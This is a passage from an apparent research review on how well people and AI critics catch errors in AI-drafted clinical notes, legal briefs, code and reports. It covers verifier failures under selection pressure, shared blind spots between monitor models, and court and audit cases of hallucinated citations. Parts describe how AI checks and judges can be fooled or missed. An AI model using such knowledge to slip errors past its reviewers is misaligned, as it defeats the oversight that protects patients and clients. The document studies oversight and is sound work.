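On AI-written summaries, VeriFact's best versions agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict on 88.8% of short claims and 92.7% of full sentences. Individual clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% of the claims and 84.7% of the sentences. Chung and colleagues say this suggests that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at checking text against a record.

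The comparison favours the software because it measures VeriFact against a majority verdict but the clinicians against one another. Two clinicians who are each right 94% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, agree only about 89% of the time. The clinicians' 88.5% agreement on short claims therefore suggests that a typical clinician is right about 94% of the time, compared with 88.8% for VeriFact. For full sentences, the same method gives about 92%, roughly level with VeriFact.

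Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how many errors the software catches. If the software's verdicts on the summary with the breathing tube were right, a program that approved every statement in it would have scored 90% without catching any errors.

VeriFact also does not check for omissions, so it would miss that the invented discharge summary leaves out the penicillin reaction. It treats the whole record as true, including old notes that later ones correct, so an admission list could "support" the blood thinner. Splitting text into claims also creates errors. In one case, the model produced the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eye, which such a scan cannot show. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *FactEHR*, found that models differ greatly at this step, and that Llama-3 produced fewer and less consistent facts than Gemini. VeriFact's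 published figures come from a Llama 3.1 model, which also wrote the summaries it judged. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, have since released verdicts from several other models.

Chung and colleagues suggest that a hospital could use VeriFact's scores to reject and revise drafts before a clinician sees them. That would remove many errors, but it would also put the software under the kind of selection pressure that caused the learned verifier to err in the puzzles. The remaining errors would be the ones VeriFact can't detect, and the doctor would receive them in drafts with good scores.

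### AI critics and judges

A critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's output, and a judge is one that scores it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to point out bugs in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it caught alone, and they made fewer false reports than it did.

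Recent models can find errors that experts have missed. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 research papers in Lean by hand, and reviewed each one in depth. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found errors in 11 of the 50 formal statements. In seven others, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption the theorem needs. People checked these findings and made the corrections.

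This is strong evidence that specialists plus a critic can do better than specialists alone, at least when the critic can often support its objections with counterexamples. It doesn't show how the models would have done without the specialists, or how many false alarms people had to dismiss. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) partly addresses missed errors. In its tests on textbook theorems, a two-stage AI review missed about one in six of the errors that people had confirmed. But the majority of human reviewers had also accepted at least three unfaithful translations, which Lean exposed.

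AI judges of code also differ in quality. Reddy M and Karmakar compared judges' assessments with the results of real tests on two standard sets of programming problems. The weaker judge's choices became less reliable as it picked from more candidates, while a stronger judge's choices stayed significantly more reliable. A model instructed to persuade the judge did not get higher scores. Picking the highest-scoring answer from many honest attempts was enough to produce large overestimates.

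False alarms matter more as drafts improve. Suppose a critic flags 80% of false statements and 5% of true ones. If five of 1,000 statements are false, it will flag four false statements and about 50 true ones, so only one alarm in 13 or 14 is real. The doctor still has only 54 statements to check instead of 1,000. But if she stops taking the alarms seriously after a dozen false ones, or changes statements just because the software flagged them, she loses much of the benefit.

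### Why a second model may miss the same error

Adding a second critic to compensate for an unreliable one works well only if the two make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues note that when a model has learned an error in training, every answer it samples will repeat it, so asking the model several times doesn't help. Different models may share an error if they learned from much the same text. If thousands of web pages list the same outdated drug dose, two models from different companies may both accept it.

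If each critic misses 20% of errors and their misses are independent, two critics both miss 4%. But if shared training makes every critic miss the same 15% of errors, and their other misses are independent, two critics both miss just over 15%. Testing one critic would not reveal the difference, because each critic alone still misses 20%.

| Number of critics | Missed by all, per 1,000 errors, if misses are unrelated | Missed by all if they share blind spots |
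|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 153 |
| 3 | 8 | 150 |

When the models share blind spots, the third critic catches only about three more errors per 1,000. A person who catches half of what the first two missed would catch 76, even though she is a much worse reviewer than either model. This is the best argument for keeping a human reviewer after good machine checks, but it depends on her knowing something the models don't, such as that the patient bled on day six. The Spanish family doctors often reached the same wrong diagnosis as the AI without seeing its answer, so they had the same blind spots as the software.

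Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence. Eigner and colleagues say it is no evidence that a check addressed the right claim, because two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree. They recommend combining tools that work on different principles, such as formal proof and numerical calculation, but admit that even independently written programs are known to fail together. In their own system, one AI writes the input for every tool, so a single misreading could affect them all.

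### Which tasks a machine can check

Ding and colleagues rank the ways of verifying a research result. They put formal proof at the top, followed by software tests and physical experiments, and place both human judgement and model judgement in the bottom group.

| Work | Machine check | What a machine can establish | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theorem | Yes | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement is the intended one |
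| Software with a formal specification | Yes | The code meets the specification | Whether the specification is right |
| Other software | Part | The code passes its tests | Situations nobody tested |
| Statistical analysis | Part | A second program gets the same numbers | Whether the data and the test suit the question |
| Legal brief | Part | The cited cases exist | Whether they support the argument, and which cases are missing |
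| Discharge summary | Part | Most statements match the record, and required fields are complete | Errors in the record, other omissions and the follow-up plan |
| Choice of treatment, legal strategy or military action | None | At most, that the choice breaks no fixed rule, such as a maximum dose | Whether it is a good choice |

Some work can move up this table. If a hospital records every change of medication in a standard form, software can check the blood thinner by lookup, without a language model interpreting old notes. The work at the bottom is harder to move, because nobody has written down what a right answer would be. For example, whether six weeks is too long to wait for a blood test depends on how likely this woman is to bleed again, and a second model's estimate of that would be only another opinion.

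## What happens to review in working systems

Hospitals and software companies use generative AI to draft work that people then approve. Their systems log how much reviewers change, how long a draft stays open and whether anyone comments before approving it. Nobody planted errors in these drafts, so there is no list of known errors, and the logs can't show which errors a reviewer missed.

### How often the drafts are wrong

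AI scribes are the best-studied case. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors compared GPT-4's notes on mock primary care consultations with the transcripts, sentence by sentence. Of 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, 1.47% contained hallucinations. The doctors judged 44% of these to be major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also wrongly left out 3.45% of the 49,590 transcript sentences, and 16.7% of these omissions were major.

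Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. That is true per error, but omissions were so much more common that 100 notes contained about 64 major omissions and 19 major hallucinations.

These figures come from researchers testing prompts for their own product on a 2023 model. The totals include prompts that worked badly, so they are not error rates for scribes in use. One prompt produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions in 25 notes, while another produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions.

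*One note in three*, which collected the earlier audits of scribes, also ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes in the summer of 2026. Of the 565 resulting notes, 31.3% had at least one error that survived a strict review by AI models. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In a consultation about chest pain, a scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy although the patient's answer was inaudible, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors, a far smaller share than in the earlier audits.

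Much of that disagreement may come from how strictly each audit counted errors. When the researchers varied the review standard on a sample of their notes, the share found to contain an error ranged from 28% to 97%. Two clinicians who were asked to confirm the errors upheld all but one of the 33 verified errors they saw, but also all 13 suspected errors that the AI models had rejected. The researchers acknowledge that either nearly everything on the list was a real error, or clinicians tend to confirm any suspected error they are asked to check.

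The best figures for live care come from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). Over two months in 2024, 31 doctors at a Californian health system used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of these drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found an error they thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

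### What clinicians change and how long it takes

Clinicians edit the medical content of AI-drafted notes as well as the wording. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes at another Californian medical centre. Tests, procedures or orders were involved in 40% of the passages, symptoms in 30%, medicines in 27% and diagnoses in 26%; some passages fell into more than one category. Only 7% involved tone or how certain the text sounded. In one example, a draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump", and the clinician changed it to 500 mg.

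An edit is not necessarily a correction, though. In another example, a clinician changed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", which added detail to a statement that was already true. Guo and colleagues also chose only notes that clinicians had edited, so their figures describe the edits clinicians make but not how often they make them.

In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words to each note and deleted a median of zero. They may have been filling in omissions, or adding things nobody had said aloud. The family doctors in *Ambient scribe in general practice* reported adjusting nearly every summary, and almost all had to type in the physical examination themselves. One kept making personal notes because he couldn't rely on the scribe.

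Doctors differ widely in how much they edit. Taylor and colleagues found that the typical doctor changed 9% of the scribe's words, but the averages for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorts 207 clinicians by their editing habits and finds that 28 rewrote drafts heavily. Only four (2%) accepted drafts almost unchanged, and these appear to be the rubber-stampers that critics of human review worry about.

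The review *For the record* calls measurements of editing time uncommon and gives an average of 4.5 minutes per draft in simulations. At the pace of the clinicians in the VeriFact study, 4.5 minutes is enough to check about two statements against a patient's record. Doctors who have just finished the consultation presumably check from memory, which is much faster.

*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared notes that the same clinicians wrote with and without an AI scribe in 14 American emergency departments. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters with the scribe but spent about the same time editing. The median difference was ten seconds, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a minute less to a minute and a half more.

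The scribe may still have saved time, because the clock started only once a first draft existed and so left out the time a clinician would have spent composing one. Clinicians spent about as long revising the scribe's draft as revising their own. That could be too little time, since a person revising her own draft already knows what she meant. The clock also stopped after 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity, so it may have missed some of the most careful reading.

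### Errors that nobody noticed

Taylor and colleagues found serious errors in 5.3% of the rated drafts. If that rate also held for the rest, the scribe made serious errors in about 400 of its 7,545 drafts. Nobody knows how many of them ended up in patients' records. The doctors who rated the drafts were also responsible for the notes, so any errors they overlooked weren't counted. The rating form also showed them what to look for, and they might not have looked for the same things in the other 7,189 drafts.

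The amount of editing can't fill this gap. Doctors found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated, so some of the 14.9% of notes they left entirely unedited must have been good.

Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of unedited notes over time to detect a decline in vigilance. This would be easy because the software already records it, but changes in editing are hard to interpret. If the share of words that doctors change fell from 9% to 5% over a year, the scribe might have improved or the doctors might have stopped reading closely, and the log would look the same either way. A rise could mean that doctors were reading more closely or that an update had made the scribe worse.

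To tell these apart, a hospital needs a second, independent check. Suppose doctors correct 30 errors in a batch of drafts. An auditor who hasn't seen the corrections then compares the original drafts with the recordings and finds 40 errors, 20 of which the doctors had corrected. The doctors caught half of the errors the auditor found, which suggests that the drafts contained about 60 errors and that the doctors missed about 30. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see.

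*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* comes closest to giving a detection rate for an error that nobody planted. An audit of 50 AI drafts found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who edited that draft removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in. The audit also found six omissions, but when the same six doctors wrote the notes without AI, they left out the same items 21 times out of 36. Most of those items probably didn't matter much.

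Five out of six is far better than the result for planted errors in replies to patients, where most doctors missed each error. A single invention is weak evidence, but other research also suggests that reviewers can catch errors. *For the record* reports that human review of notes from speech recognition software cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. That software makes different mistakes, though, because a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, unlike a false statement in fluent prose.

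Clinicians may well review AI scribes' notes better than the experiments suggest, because they were in the room for the visit. The NYU Langone pilot suggests that summaries of long hospital stays are harder to review, even in real use.

### A limited budget for checking

Atiku and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, propose that each clinician has a "verification budget", a limit on the mental effort she will spend checking a tool's output. When errors make checking take more effort than that, she stops trusting the tool altogether. One clinician called the output "untrustworthy garbage" and couldn't tell what was real. A clinician who has lost trust still has to sign the notes, so she checks them even more closely, and the tool stays in use but loses much of its value.

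Employers can also reduce the time available for checking. Atiku and Olakotan describe managers who respond to the time an AI scribe saves by scheduling more patients. Clinicians then have more notes to check and less time for each. One clinician's new employer provided AI tools and expected the clinician to eventually see at least 21 patients a day.

The idea is plausible, but nobody has measured such a budget. It rests on 39 passages from five discussions on Reddit, where people post under pseudonyms. Atiku and Olakotan say they can't tell at what point checking stops working, or whether tired reviewers approve unsafe notes. The source also favours accounts from clinicians who are exhausted by checking, because those who have quietly stopped checking have nothing to complain about. Stopping is the more dangerous response, and the experiments suggest that it is common.

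### What the draft shows and what the reviewer needs to know

Some people who must verify an AI's output lack the knowledge, time or authority to do so, and patience wouldn't make up for that. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) call this "oversight asymmetry" in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*. They developed the idea by considering how newborn babies are discharged from hospital.

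In one discussion that Atiku and colleagues studied, a parent described a doctor who wanted to remove a baby's feeding tube. The nurses argued for keeping it one more day, and the doctor agreed. The researchers think the nurses' view came from watching the baby feed. In another discussion, a doctor had received an AI-written summary of an adult patient's hospital stay. It listed the medicines the patient had started but left out the reason for an unusual combination of painkillers and whether the patient had ever had a seizure.

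The study combines the two. Suppose AI drafts the baby's discharge summary from notes that record when the tube came out but not why the nurses wanted to wait. The reviewer checks the date and finds that it is right. But to judge whether the baby is ready to go home, she needs to know what worried the nurses and whether the problem has gone away. A link to the record won't help, because the record doesn't contain that information. She has to ask the nurses or the parents. If she learns that the baby still feeds badly, she also needs the power to delay the discharge.

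The same difficulty could affect other lines of such a summary. The draft statements below are invented, but each is based on a problem people described in the discussions.

| The draft shows | The reviewer needs to know | Who might know |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding tube removed on Tuesday | Why the nurses wanted to wait, and how the baby has fed since | The nurses and parents |
| Parents taught newborn care | Whether they can manage alone | The nurse who taught them, and the parents |
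| Screening blood test sent | Who will follow up the result | Possibly nobody, since doctors disagreed about whose job it was |
| Discharged home | Whether the home is safe | The family and social workers |

Reviewers can know enough to object to a decision but lack the authority to stop it. In one account, every nurse on a unit refused to sign a baby's discharge papers because they considered the discharge unsafe. The manager completed the paperwork and the baby went home.

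A requirement to check does not by itself create an asymmetry. One nurse practitioner was sometimes the only clinician to see a patient all day, but a senior doctor had to review the patient before any discharge. Atiku and colleagues count this as shared oversight that works, because the nurse practitioner always had someone to take a concern to. Another clinician checked every AI summary, added what was missing and still spent at most half as long as before. Several others found summaries useful because each statement linked to the note it came from.

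Atiku and colleagues read 64 discussions on Reddit, only seven of which were mainly about AI in clinical documentation or communication. They did not observe anyone using AI to discharge newborns, and they present the asymmetry as a hypothesis to test. They also don't say how much time or knowledge is too little, so two people could examine the same ward and disagree about whether it has the problem. The concept is still useful as a list of questions for a hospital to ask before it makes someone responsible for a draft. For the invented discharge summary, one question would be whether the doctor who signs can reach the ward team that stopped the blood thinner.

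### When reviewers can't keep up

Reviewers outside medicine describe similar pressure. Tate and Yang's *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, a 2026 comment article from Victoria University of Wellington, draws on an industry panel and conversations with organisations that use generative AI. Staff who know how to prompt a model can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on subjects they know little about. An expert then has to spend hours correcting it. Some experts said they occasionally have to "let it go" because they can't cope with the volume.

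Tate and Yang say that the author of a draft used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have now reversed. The shares can reverse without the reviewer doing more work. If a report used to take eight hours to write and two to review, and now takes half an hour to write and two hours to review, the reviewer's share has risen from 20% to 80%, but she still spends two hours on it. Her workload grows if each report takes longer to fix, or if she now receives four times as many. Tate and Yang report both complaints but measure neither. They also fear that exhausted experts will resign and be replaced by more junior people, who trust AI more.

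Software companies keep better records, because developers submit code changes as "pull requests" that colleagues can comment on and approve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) presents data from a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

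This is what one would expect from people with more to review and no extra time. But approving a change without comment doesn't prove that nobody read it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 code reviewers, respondents ranked writing feedback lower among their uses of time when AI had written the code, but ranked working through difficult logic the same. So some reviewers may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment. Towards the end of the period, the company also began letting software approve some changes, so part of the fall in human review was a management decision.

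When people did review AI-written changes, they seem to have given them more attention than other changes. At the same company, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to final acceptance. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent on the changes. The extra comments didn't lead to more rounds of revision. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

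Many changes by coding agents get no visible human review. Of the 33,596 changes that *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers, about 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% showed some human participation. That 16% overstates the checking, because more than a quarter of the human comments gave instructions to an agent, but it also misses people who read the code without commenting. None of these studies counted the bugs that got through, so they can't show whether the software became less reliable.

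### Losing the skill to check

The most cited recent evidence for the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspected growths on the video. The software doesn't generate text.

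The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive without it.

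There are good reasons to doubt that the software caused the whole fall. The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so other changes over the same period could have contributed. The number of procedures in the data, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find less. The patients may also have differed. After the software arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than they had without it before. If the software helps at all, something other than lost skill probably lowered the rates. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose much skill, although it is long enough to form a habit of waiting for the software to mark something.

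The study is therefore a reason to look for the same effect in other work, but a weak basis for predicting its size. People who draft with generative AI might lose a different skill. One doctor in the discussions that Atiku and colleagues studied stopped using AI scribes partly because he organised and checked his thinking while writing the note. A hospital could test for such a loss by having doctors write some notes unaided before they get a scribe and again a year later, and comparing them with a similar group who never use one.

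## Court records, incident reports and surveys

Court records describe failed checks in much more detail than software logs do, because the opposing side has a reason to look for errors that a reviewer missed, and the judge may then ask how they got into the filing. The records cover only failures that somebody noticed.

### Asking the chatbot for proof

The first well-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to federal case law and used ChatGPT for research. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, records that their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned these decisions, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers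 and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the false citations instead of correcting the record.

The copies looked like independent evidence but came from the same system as the citations. Searching a court database for the case names would have exposed the problem in minutes.

### A brief that three people handled

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a 2026 dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, involved an error that was harder to catch. The lawyer who signed the plaintiffs' brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its test of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer used the tool to help draft and condense arguments, then gave the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check. He filed the brief on January 22 without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking the citations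 after their review.

Five days later, the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. According to the judge's order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the lawyer admitted within a day that he had used generative AI, blamed an oversight in the paralegal's review, and filed a corrected brief. In the corrected brief, he had removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements.

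One of them cited a 2002 decision to support the idea that fiduciaries, such as company directors, almost always share the financial interests of the organisations they serve. The decision exists, but concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea. The lawyer nevertheless told the court on January 29 that his authorities were real and supported his arguments.

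The court eventually ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. It did not penalise the firm, which already required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics. The firm also had two people assigned to check the citations, but the false statements still reached the court. They reached it again after the opponents had pointed out the problem, because correcting them meant reading the decisions and rethinking the argument. The plaintiffs still won the fee dispute.

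In *Lexos v. Overstock*, also from 2026, one lawyer received his colleagues' drafts on the day they were due. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) records that he read them in full but did not check the citations because none caught his attention. Another lawyer on the case never looked at the documents before filing. Reading for anything odd gave the first lawyer little protection against faulty citations that looked normal.

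### Real cases cited for the wrong point

Social Science Space's analysis of incidents up to December 2025 found that fabricated citations were the most common error, though misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. Fabricated citations are the easiest of these to notice, so they are probably overrepresented among the errors people found, and misrepresentations are probably underrepresented. Some of the incidents involved Grammarly, which many people use only to tidy their prose.

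Legal research tools that search real documents before answering should invent fewer cases, but they can still misstate what a case decided. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites error rates of 17% to 33% from *Hallucination Free?*, a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that tested leading tools of this kind. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so the 33% does not mean that a third of the citations were fictitious. They ran the tests in 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current tools. The distinction between invented and misstated cases still matters, because checking that a cited case exists exposes only the invented ones.

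New Jersey's public defenders tried a similar approach. They put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of the answers had problems. Some contained invented citations or wrong references to the sources, but the 66% also includes answers that were incomplete or wordy, or that missed a legal nuance, so it isn't comparable with the 17% to 33%. The office instead adopted a search tool that returns passages from the office's past briefs and uses AI to summarise them, but not to write new arguments.

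### Counting the cases

Charlotin's database held 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 2,334 in November 2026. The quarterly number of cases fell during 2026. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to November 23. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

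Some of that fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. Haber's *The Invisible Ripple Effect* reports that the database held 979 cases on March 1, 2026. If courts decided the first-quarter cases at an even pace, it now holds about 1,250 decided up to that date, so Charlotin must have added more than a fifth of them after March 1. If the third-quarter count is equally incomplete, that quarter had as many cases as the first.

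The total also isn't a count of professionals who failed to check, because most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks (2026), *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, while the British tracker in Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, also includes suspected cases.

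None of these counts gives an error rate. A flawed filing enters Charlotin's database only if somebody notices the flaw, the court writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. The 376 cases from the third quarter would represent about 750 flawed filings if half of all flawed filings reached the database, and about 7,500 if one in 20 did. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of filings written with AI.

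Opponents can't be relied on to notice errors, either. In *Lifetime Well v. IBSpot.com*, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places in a motion where the lawyers had misquoted an authority, misstated what it stood for or relied on one from an irrelevant jurisdiction. The judge then waited for the other side's response, which flagged one false quotation. Without the judge's own check, the record might have shown only that error.

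Charlotin said in 2025 he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found. He now says there aren't that many, "all things considered". Both statements could be true, because even several thousand flawed filings would be a tiny share of everything courts receive.

### Do sanctions keep lawyers checking?

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs before filing them because fines, malpractice claims and damage to their reputation raise the stakes. In Cao's model, people verify work when their ability to tell good from bad, multiplied by the stakes, at least equals the cost of checking. Cao cites a 2023 sanctions decision and a 2023 court order requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI. These show that courts can punish lawyers for not checking, but they don't measure how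 many lawyers check.

A lawyer's expected fine for not checking a brief can be much smaller than the cost of checking it. Suppose checking takes her four hours at $300 an hour, or $1,200. If an unchecked brief has a one in ten chance of containing a false citation, and the court notices half of such errors, she has a 5% chance of being caught. With a fine of $2,500, the amount in *Leiske*, her expected fine is $125. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court ordered another lawyer to pay $2,500 in February 2026.

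Checking would still pay if getting caught cost her more than $24,000 in total, and losing one important client could easily cost that much. Cao may therefore be right about reputation, even if fines alone would deter few people. But if a better tool cut the chance of a false citation to one in 100, the total loss would have to exceed $240,000 for checking to pay. Fixed penalties, like bonuses for accurate results, give people less reason to check as errors become rarer.

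The case counts don't show whether deterrence works. According to Haber, the number of filings in which American federal courts identified fabricated citations rose from three in 2023 to 56 by early July 2025, despite the publicity around *Mata*. But far more people were using AI by then, so the number could have risen even if deterrence had some effect. Better tools could explain the apparent fall in 2026. One test would be to compare lawyers with people who represent themselves. Both groups benefit from better tools, but only lawyers risk their careers, so a faster fall among lawyers would be evidence for deterrence.

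Individual cases show that the threat of punishment does not always make lawyers check AI output. The lawyer in *Leiske* led his firm's internal AI training, so he almost certainly knew the risk. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) describes lawyers who replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected one that contained more. Penalties may also encourage people to hide what went wrong. Brinsa describes a federal lawyer who blamed fabricated quotations on mistakenly filing a draft, without disclosing that he had used AI. But these cases can't show how often deterrence works, since a database of failures leaves out the lawyers who checked because of *Mata*.

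### Reports that cite sources nobody wrote

Government and consulting reports have no opposing side with a reason to check the references. In 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report on the Australian government's system for penalising welfare recipients. The Associated Press reported that Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, had found references to works that did not exist. One credited a law professor with a book outside her field that Rudge had never heard of. The report also contained an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment. The corrected report kept the recommendations but disclosed that Deloitte had used a version of GPT-4o.

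Neither Deloitte nor the government caught the errors before publication, although anyone could have looked up the book in a library catalogue. Rudge knew enough about the field to find the reference implausible. If the recommendations could stand without the references, the references can't have been much support for them. A reviewer who checked only whether each source existed would miss that weakness.

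Haber describes a report that a White House health commission published the same year, with fabricated sources that probably came from generative AI. Officials first called the fabrications formatting issues, then issued a revised version. Consultants were still making such mistakes a year later. Hale (2026) describes in TechRadar a KPMG report about AI that was full of hallucinations.

Haber argues that the greater danger comes when other people later rely on these errors. A lawyer cites an invented precedent, another lawyer copies the citation, and each use makes the precedent look better established. Human mistakes vary from person to person, but a model can give the same false citation to many users, who then seem to confirm one another.

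The best evidence that one model's error can spread to many users comes from software. Haber cites a study of 576,000 AI-written code samples in which models sometimes recommended packages, or ready-made pieces of code, that did not exist. When researchers ran the queries again, the models consistently repeated 43% of the invented names. In another investigation, someone uploaded a package under one of these names, and people downloaded it thousands of times.

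For law and medicine, Haber mostly describes how errors could spread, and concedes that it is hard to prove they do, because any known example has already been caught. A better test would be to search later briefs and judgments for fabricated citations that courts have identified. Haber also describes the 979 cases in Charlotin's database as filings by attorneys, which overstates the evidence about professionals.

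Expert review doesn't reliably keep invented references out of the literature. Cao cites a report that found invented references in at least 50 of 300 papers examined from submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each of those papers without noticing them. Reviewers at such conferences mainly judge the research and seldom look up every reference, so they may have done their usual job well and still missed the fabrications.

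### The strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel began a war on Iran on February 28, 2026. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

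American forces were using the software company Palantir's targeting system, Maven, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Nobody outside the investigation can therefore say whether a generative model contributed to the error, or whether a reviewer approved something it had written.

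If the officials are right about the intelligence, a reviewer who compared the target with the existing file would have found a match. She would have needed a recent image or a person with current knowledge of the site to discover the mistake. If the officials are right about the warnings, someone had doubts but couldn't stop the strike. More than 1,000 targets in a day is an average of about one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent on each, since many teams may have worked in parallel and chosen some targets well in advance.

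### What people say they check

Surveys can reach people whose mistakes never become public. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, asked 63 people, mostly researchers and students in software engineering, to try an AI system for reviewing scientific literature. The system paused at three points until the user approved its work. After about 15 minutes of use, 35% rated their trust in its summaries without further human checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who expected the system to save more time tended to trust unchecked summaries more, but the link was weak.

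The answers suggest that a compulsory approval step doesn't persuade everyone that checking is necessary. But Islam and colleagues asked about trust and did not record whether anyone opened a source before approving a summary, so participants' reported trust may not match how carefully they checked. Lawyers may also be warier than these participants. Stammbach and colleagues cite interviews in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research.

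Survey answers about checking can mislead even when they are honest, because people mean different things by "checking". The lawyer in *Lexos* who read every page could truthfully have answered that he reviewed the drafts before filing. People also have a reason to overstate how much they check, because they know they are supposed to do it, and they can't report errors they never noticed.

Comparing survey answers with recorded behaviour gives some idea of how much they differ. The family doctors who used an AI scribe said they adjusted nearly every summary, whereas doctors at a Californian health system left about one note in seven unedited. These were different doctors using different tools, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated. Researchers could get a more accurate picture of lawyers' behaviour by asking them how many of the decisions cited in their last brief they had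 opened, then checking the answers against their research database's access logs.

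## Principles proposed for design and organisation

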